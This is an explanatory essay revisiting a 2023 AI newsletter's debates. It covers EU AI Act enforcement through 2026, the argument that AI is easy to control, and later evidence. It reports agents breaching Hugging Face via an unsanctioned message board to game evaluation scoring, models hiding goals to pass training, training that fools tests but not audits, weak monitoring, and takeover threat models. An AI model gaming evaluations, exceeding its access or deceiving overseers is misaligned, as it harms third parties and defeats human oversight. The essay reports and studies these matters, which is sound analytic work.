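The AI Office could settle much of this by testing models above and below the threshold for the same dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The threshold would be missing dangerous systems if small models often matched large ones, and wasting developers' and regulators' effort if most models just above it turned out to be harmless.

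### What happened to the law after 2023

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

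In 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the Council of the EU. The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months. Parliament said the necessary technical standards had to be ready first, in an explanation reposted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The same package also banned AI for making sexual images of people without their consent.

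The model rules started on time and the use rules did not, which is odd because in the 2023 dispute the governments had presented the regulation of uses as the sound part of the law and the regulation of models as the untested part. The comparison somewhat favours the model rules, since they apply to far fewer companies. Rights groups must now wait longer for the safeguards they did win. Certain users of high-risk systems do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until December 2027, and the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft form in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

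The amendments also make the distinction between regulating models and regulating their uses less clear. Where one company makes both a model and the system based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise both. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists exceptions for which national authorities remain responsible, including police, border control, courts and financial institutions.

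### Have the model rules burdened small firms?

The prediction that investors would flee did not hold for Mistral. Meyer reported that the company raised €385 million at a valuation of about $2 billion in the days around the agreement. The investors had presumably decided before the deal, so this shows only that the prospect of regulation had not deterred them.

Mensch's later opinion is better evidence, because he had campaigned against the rules. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in March 2025 he still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but he called it "workable" and was more worried about Europe's fragmented market than about regulation. He said this, though, five months before the Act's duties for models began, and one successful company's experience doesn't show how the Act affected start-ups that never found funding.

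The paperwork has become more demanding since enforcement began. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". The office expected developers to have drafted their documentation and checked whether their models posed systemic risk, and it asked extra questions of those whose models did. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so he knows the work involved but also has a commercial reason to stress it.

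The rules impose costs on developers, but they were also supposed to help small firms that build on other companies' models by getting them the documentation they need. The AI Office has opened a channel through which these firms can report developers that fail to provide it. To settle the matter, the office would have to publish what compliance costs developers of different sizes, how many of these complaints it receives, and how many lead to better documentation. The three governments' fears would look justified if small developers paid heavily while firms that build on others' models still could not get the documentation they needed.

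### Do codes of conduct work?

The EU combined law with a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the underlying legal duties some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, and Meta refused. Under a purely voluntary system, Meta could have avoided the commitments altogether, as X did when it left the disinformation code.

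The year from August 2025 to August 2026 came close to the experiment that France, Germany and Italy had wanted. Developers had duties and a code, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If he was right, the flow of information that the code's supporters expected failed in an important case. This case does not show how often developers properly reported smaller problems.

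Penalties do not guarantee better information either. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

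The same month, several civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond such requests and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They warned that the most demanding duties still relied on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. The Future of Life Institute had seen the same weakness in model cards three years earlier, and making the duties binding did not remove it.

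The AI Office now has the power to examine a model and compare its findings with what the developer declared. If developers that signed the code reported accurately and corrected faults without the threat of a fine, the three governments would have a good case for relying on codes. If accurate reports came only after the office demanded access or began proceedings, Parliament would have been right to insist on penalties.

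## How dangerous advanced AI is: the week's disagreements and the evidence since

EU lawmakers based the AI Act's strictest rules on the assumption that the most capable models could do serious harm, but they did not have to say how likely a catastrophe was. Some of the people discussed in AI #41 gave estimates of the chance that AI would bring disaster for humanity, ranging from about 1% to 85%. They also disagreed about what governments should do and how soon machines might match human ability.

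### The case that AI will be easy to control

Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, had just published "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see or rewire a child's brain, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. A developer, by contrast, chooses everything a model learns from and can read and change any of its weights.

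The standard training method, gradient descent, uses that access. A computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's performance, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. Belrose and Pope argued that this would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the part of the network that held the plan could do more for performance if it did something else. Developers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which psychologists can't do with people.

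They expected values to be easy to teach. They argued that basic values cannot be very complicated, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Language models could already judge complex moral situations. A model would therefore learn morality before it became powerful, and would then want to help its developers keep it moral. Each generation of controllable AI could also help control the next.

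Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. Belrose and Pope did not accept them as evidence against their argument, because they saw a jailbreak as one more way for a person to control an AI. That is true for the user, but the developer wanted a model that would refuse and failed to make one.

### Could training miss a hidden goal?

Part of the argument was about whether a neural network is a "white box" that people can see into. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested dropping the phrase and agreeing on two facts. Developers can read and adjust every weight in a language model, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. But if a model answers "apple" instead of "banana", it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation, while aircraft designers can usually explain a plane's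 odd behavior fairly quickly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also thought that having a model's weights was different from understanding it. He added in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that people could not try again after a serious mistake, because they would not survive it.

In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Mikhail Samin disputed the inference that a model that knows human values will also hold them. Suppose a model has a goal unrelated to people but understands that it has to score well in training. It will give the answers its developers want. Gradient descent will make it better at scoring well but puts no pressure on the hidden goal, because that goal does not lower the score. A good understanding of human values would only make it easier for the model to pretend to share them.

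Pope answered that networks tend to learn the shortest computation that solves a problem, and that first working out how to serve a hidden goal adds unnecessary steps. The technical dispute is therefore largely about whether a hidden goal reduces a network's performance enough for training to remove it. Neither side had measured this in a system anywhere near as capable as the ones they were arguing about.

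Byrnes also objected that the essay assumed future AI would resemble language models. He expected something closer to a brain, which keeps changing its own connections as it thinks. Developers could not repeat an experiment exactly on such a system, because even reading the morning paper would change it. Belrose denied that her argument depended on language models and said it held wherever developers could optimize a network directly. Byrnes found both optimistic and pessimistic accounts of language models plausible.

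Mowshowitz did not rebut the essay in detail, because an earlier written exchange with Pope had been unproductive. He thought the essay offered some marginal reasons for hope but was wrong on its main claims. He agreed that a 1% risk would be acceptable, given the alternatives, if the figure were right.

### What tests of real models found in 2026

The leading systems of 2026 are still language models, so they are a reasonable test of what Belrose and Pope expected. Some results support their view. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut a model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about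 well-behaved AIs also helped.

But when the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, the model improved on that test but not on separate audits. This is a mild version of Samin's worry, since the model had learned to give good answers on the kind of cases its trainers checked. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two reports, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Some ways of teaching values carry over to new situations, but Belrose and Pope had expected this to be the normal result.

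Lindsey's update also bears on the white-box argument, where Byrnes's two facts have held up well. Lindsey's team has had full access to Claude's weights, but it is moving away from trying to explain networks completely because that has proved too difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

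The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provided evidence from outside the laboratory. METR, an evaluation group that had changed its name from ARC Evals the week AI #41 came out, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Belrose and Pope had counted a developer's full control over an AI's surroundings as a major advantage, but OpenAI did not have that control. The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored them. The incident shows agents pursuing a score by means their developer had not wanted, though that is far from a plan to take over the world.

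In October METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

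This is probably the most important evidence against the 1% estimate. If alignment training were keeping the models safe, better training could keep later models safe too, but safety that comes from limited abilities will disappear as the models improve. METR did not find that Claude was secretly hostile, and its review cannot support an estimate as high as Critch's either. Belrose and Pope's case would be much stronger if methods like those of Kutasov and colleagues kept working in more capable models, in situations the models did not recognize as tests.

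### What competition might do if alignment works

Byrnes thought a catastrophic takeover would be likely even if somebody found an easy way to align AI, because other people might not use it. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as intensely. Others may think it unethical to create minds that only obey, and a few would be happy for AI to replace humanity. He expected a world with both supervised and uncontrolled AIs, in which survival depended on whether defense was easier than attack. He admitted that reasonable people could disagree about the outcome, but he did not see how anyone could think it through and arrive at a 1% chance of such a takeover.

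Mowshowitz's version does not require anyone to intend harm. He argued that companies and governments that let AI make their decisions would beat those that kept people in charge, and that the AIs best at gaining resources would spread. Pope had answered a similar argument by saying that natural selection among AI systems is far weaker than gradient descent and developers' choices about training. That is a good reply to the claim that AIs will evolve hostile goals, but a weaker one to the first half of Mowshowitz's argument, where competitive pressure acts on the people deciding how much control to give AI.

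Belrose accepted that some AIs would be misaligned, as some people are, and thought that a serious attempt to prevent this would increase the risk of tyranny. Mowshowitz asked what she thought would happen to freedom if misaligned superintelligences were free to act. Belrose's comparison with people is reassuring only as long as no misaligned AI is far more capable than everyone trying to stop it. Her concern about tyranny is still reasonable. Pope had warned that easily controlled AI would let governments and rich companies buy loyal intelligence in bulk, so successful control could also be dangerous.

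Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of both sides' arguments. According to AI #41, he essentially endorsed Belrose and Pope's technical argument and saw only a 10% chance of losing control of the first such AI. He still put the chance of doom at 85%, because he expected people to misuse or mishandle the power it gave them.

He explained his reasoning in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), which kept the total at 85% but divided it differently. He now gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. The other 50% came from a slower process in which industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, displace those that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming. This could happen even if the AIs were perfectly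 obedient, as long as some of their owners did not mind the outcome. Critch thought that 1% to 10% of people would tolerate it, and that they would gain power as the process continued.

On these figures, a complete solution to the control problem would remove at most 35 of the 85 percentage points, but the figures are guesses. Critch based his view of developers' attitudes on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who may not be typical of the people who run mines or freight companies. He had also founded a healthcare company, partly to keep the economy serving people, so his work and his forecast reinforce each other. The 2026 research on Claude provides little evidence about this part of his estimate, which is mostly a prediction about human behavior.

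### Limiting hardware and charging for risk

On the day Google announced Gemini, the US Senate held a closed forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". One participant was the chief executive of MIRI, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that existing systems did not threaten human survival. But he said extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone had solved alignment, and that a solution might take generations.

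MIRI wanted an international coalition whose members would pledge not to build such systems until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The coalition would enforce this by controlling advanced chips, because they are the hardest ingredient to get. Congress could start with a register of the chips' locations, owners and uses. Eventually, the coalition would keep all frontier hardware in a limited number of large computer clusters under common monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or armies. It would use export controls to stop other countries from buying or making the chips.

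Mowshowitz was delighted that somebody was finally playing "to win". The plan follows from MIRI's view of the risk, and would be far out of proportion if Belrose and Pope were right. It also had practical gaps. The monitoring would depend on ways of verifying whether a cluster was developing AI, and Bourgon asked Congress to pay for research into them. Dangerous models could come within reach of people outside the approved clusters as the computing needed for a given ability falls. The plan would also concentrate control of the most powerful computers, which Pope feared. MIRI's answer was to treat all member countries alike, but it is hard to imagine the strongest ones accepting that for their armed forces.

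In *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* (Soares, 2023), Soares proposed that AI developers compensate people now for the risk of killing them later. He argued that they would have to pay in advance because insurers would sell liability cover against the end of the world cheaply, since nobody would be left to claim. If a developer could not afford the payments, that would show that its project was not worth the danger.

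The blogger Scott Alexander worked out a possible price in a comment on Soares's post. He began with an estimate from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, who put the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. He valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or roughly $2 quadrillion:

0.0038 × $2,000 trillion ÷ 77 yearly payments ≈ $100 billion a year.

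By the same arithmetic, anyone whose work carried a one-in-25-million chance of ending the world would owe about $1 million a year. Alexander's main objection was that inventors would have to pay for all the harm they might do, while most of the benefits went to other people. Such a rule would stop almost any activity that involves a trade-off. Mowshowitz considered this a vital point, but he didn't believe the 0.38% figure and doubted that any insurer would sell real cover at a similar price. The plan can't settle that disagreement, because somebody has to choose the probability before anyone can calculate the payment.

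AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, a related but more practical idea. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the market puts a price on the risk. This could work for an AI accident that did billions of dollars of damage. For extinction, it runs into the problem Soares started with, because investors have no reason to worry about losing money if they would be dead.

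### Open models and the fate of the executive order

MIRI's plan was almost the opposite of what the AI Alliance wanted. The usual case for open models is that outsiders can examine them for faults, and that universities and small companies don't have to depend on a few large suppliers. Mowshowitz thought the Alliance had added nothing new to the argument, and he still objected that users could cheaply remove the safeguards.

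Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed that the safeguards were easy to remove, but thought it was too late to prevent unaligned models and that defenders should protect whatever criminals might attack with them. Customers could sometimes remove the safeguards from closed models too, if the developer let them train their own versions. Mowshowitz replied that the company running a closed model could at least watch for this and filter suspicious requests. He also thought the open models of 2023 were weak enough for the harm to be manageable. The two were close on that point, since Narayanan's defenses would be useful in either case. They disagreed about whether to restrict stronger open models later, which depends on whether defenders can prepare before such models become dangerous.

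Trump kept his promise, reported in AI #41, to cancel Biden's executive order. Mowshowitz had welcomed a public debate on it, because polls consistently showed that Americans were wary of AI. In the same issue he ridiculed Vice President Kamala Harris for saying that a threat could be "existential" to a pensioner who lost her savings to an AI scam. He still concluded that people who wanted reasonable AI policy would have to hope she won.

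Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was signed, which removed the basis for its reporting rule. Three days later he signed a replacement that told officials to review actions taken under the old order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. That June, the AI Safety Institute, which MIRI had wanted to have the power to halt dangerous projects, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MIRI had also taken its proposals to Congress, whose laws a new president cannot revoke alone, but Congress did not adopt MIRI's licensing plan.

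### How the forecasts of AGI have fared

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, "No AGI by end of 2026, mark my words." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was confident that it would not come within five years, or by December 2028. LeCun may have meant something well beyond human ability, since Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, quoted him in a remark about superintelligence.

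Mowshowitz did not expect AGI within a few years either, but he found it odd that this now counted as skepticism. Legg recalled that only about five years earlier, many skeptics said superintelligence would not arrive in the next century.

With less than four weeks left, Marcus looks likely to be right if AGI has to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimization tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI real freelance projects, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did work at least as good as a human professional's in 41.3% of cases. The best system had managed 2.5% a year earlier. If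 AGI only has to reason across many subjects, it could be said to have arrived already. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so public results don't quite settle the question even on the strict definition.

Critch's 2024 forecast gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. 2025 ended without general agreement that AGI had arrived. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update reports that all its forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

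If they are right, LeCun has a good chance of being wrong with a year to spare, even on a demanding definition. But their forecasts have changed quickly. Before this update, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at a single company. Similar measurements from other laboratories would show whether that company is typical and whether faster research is producing more capable models.
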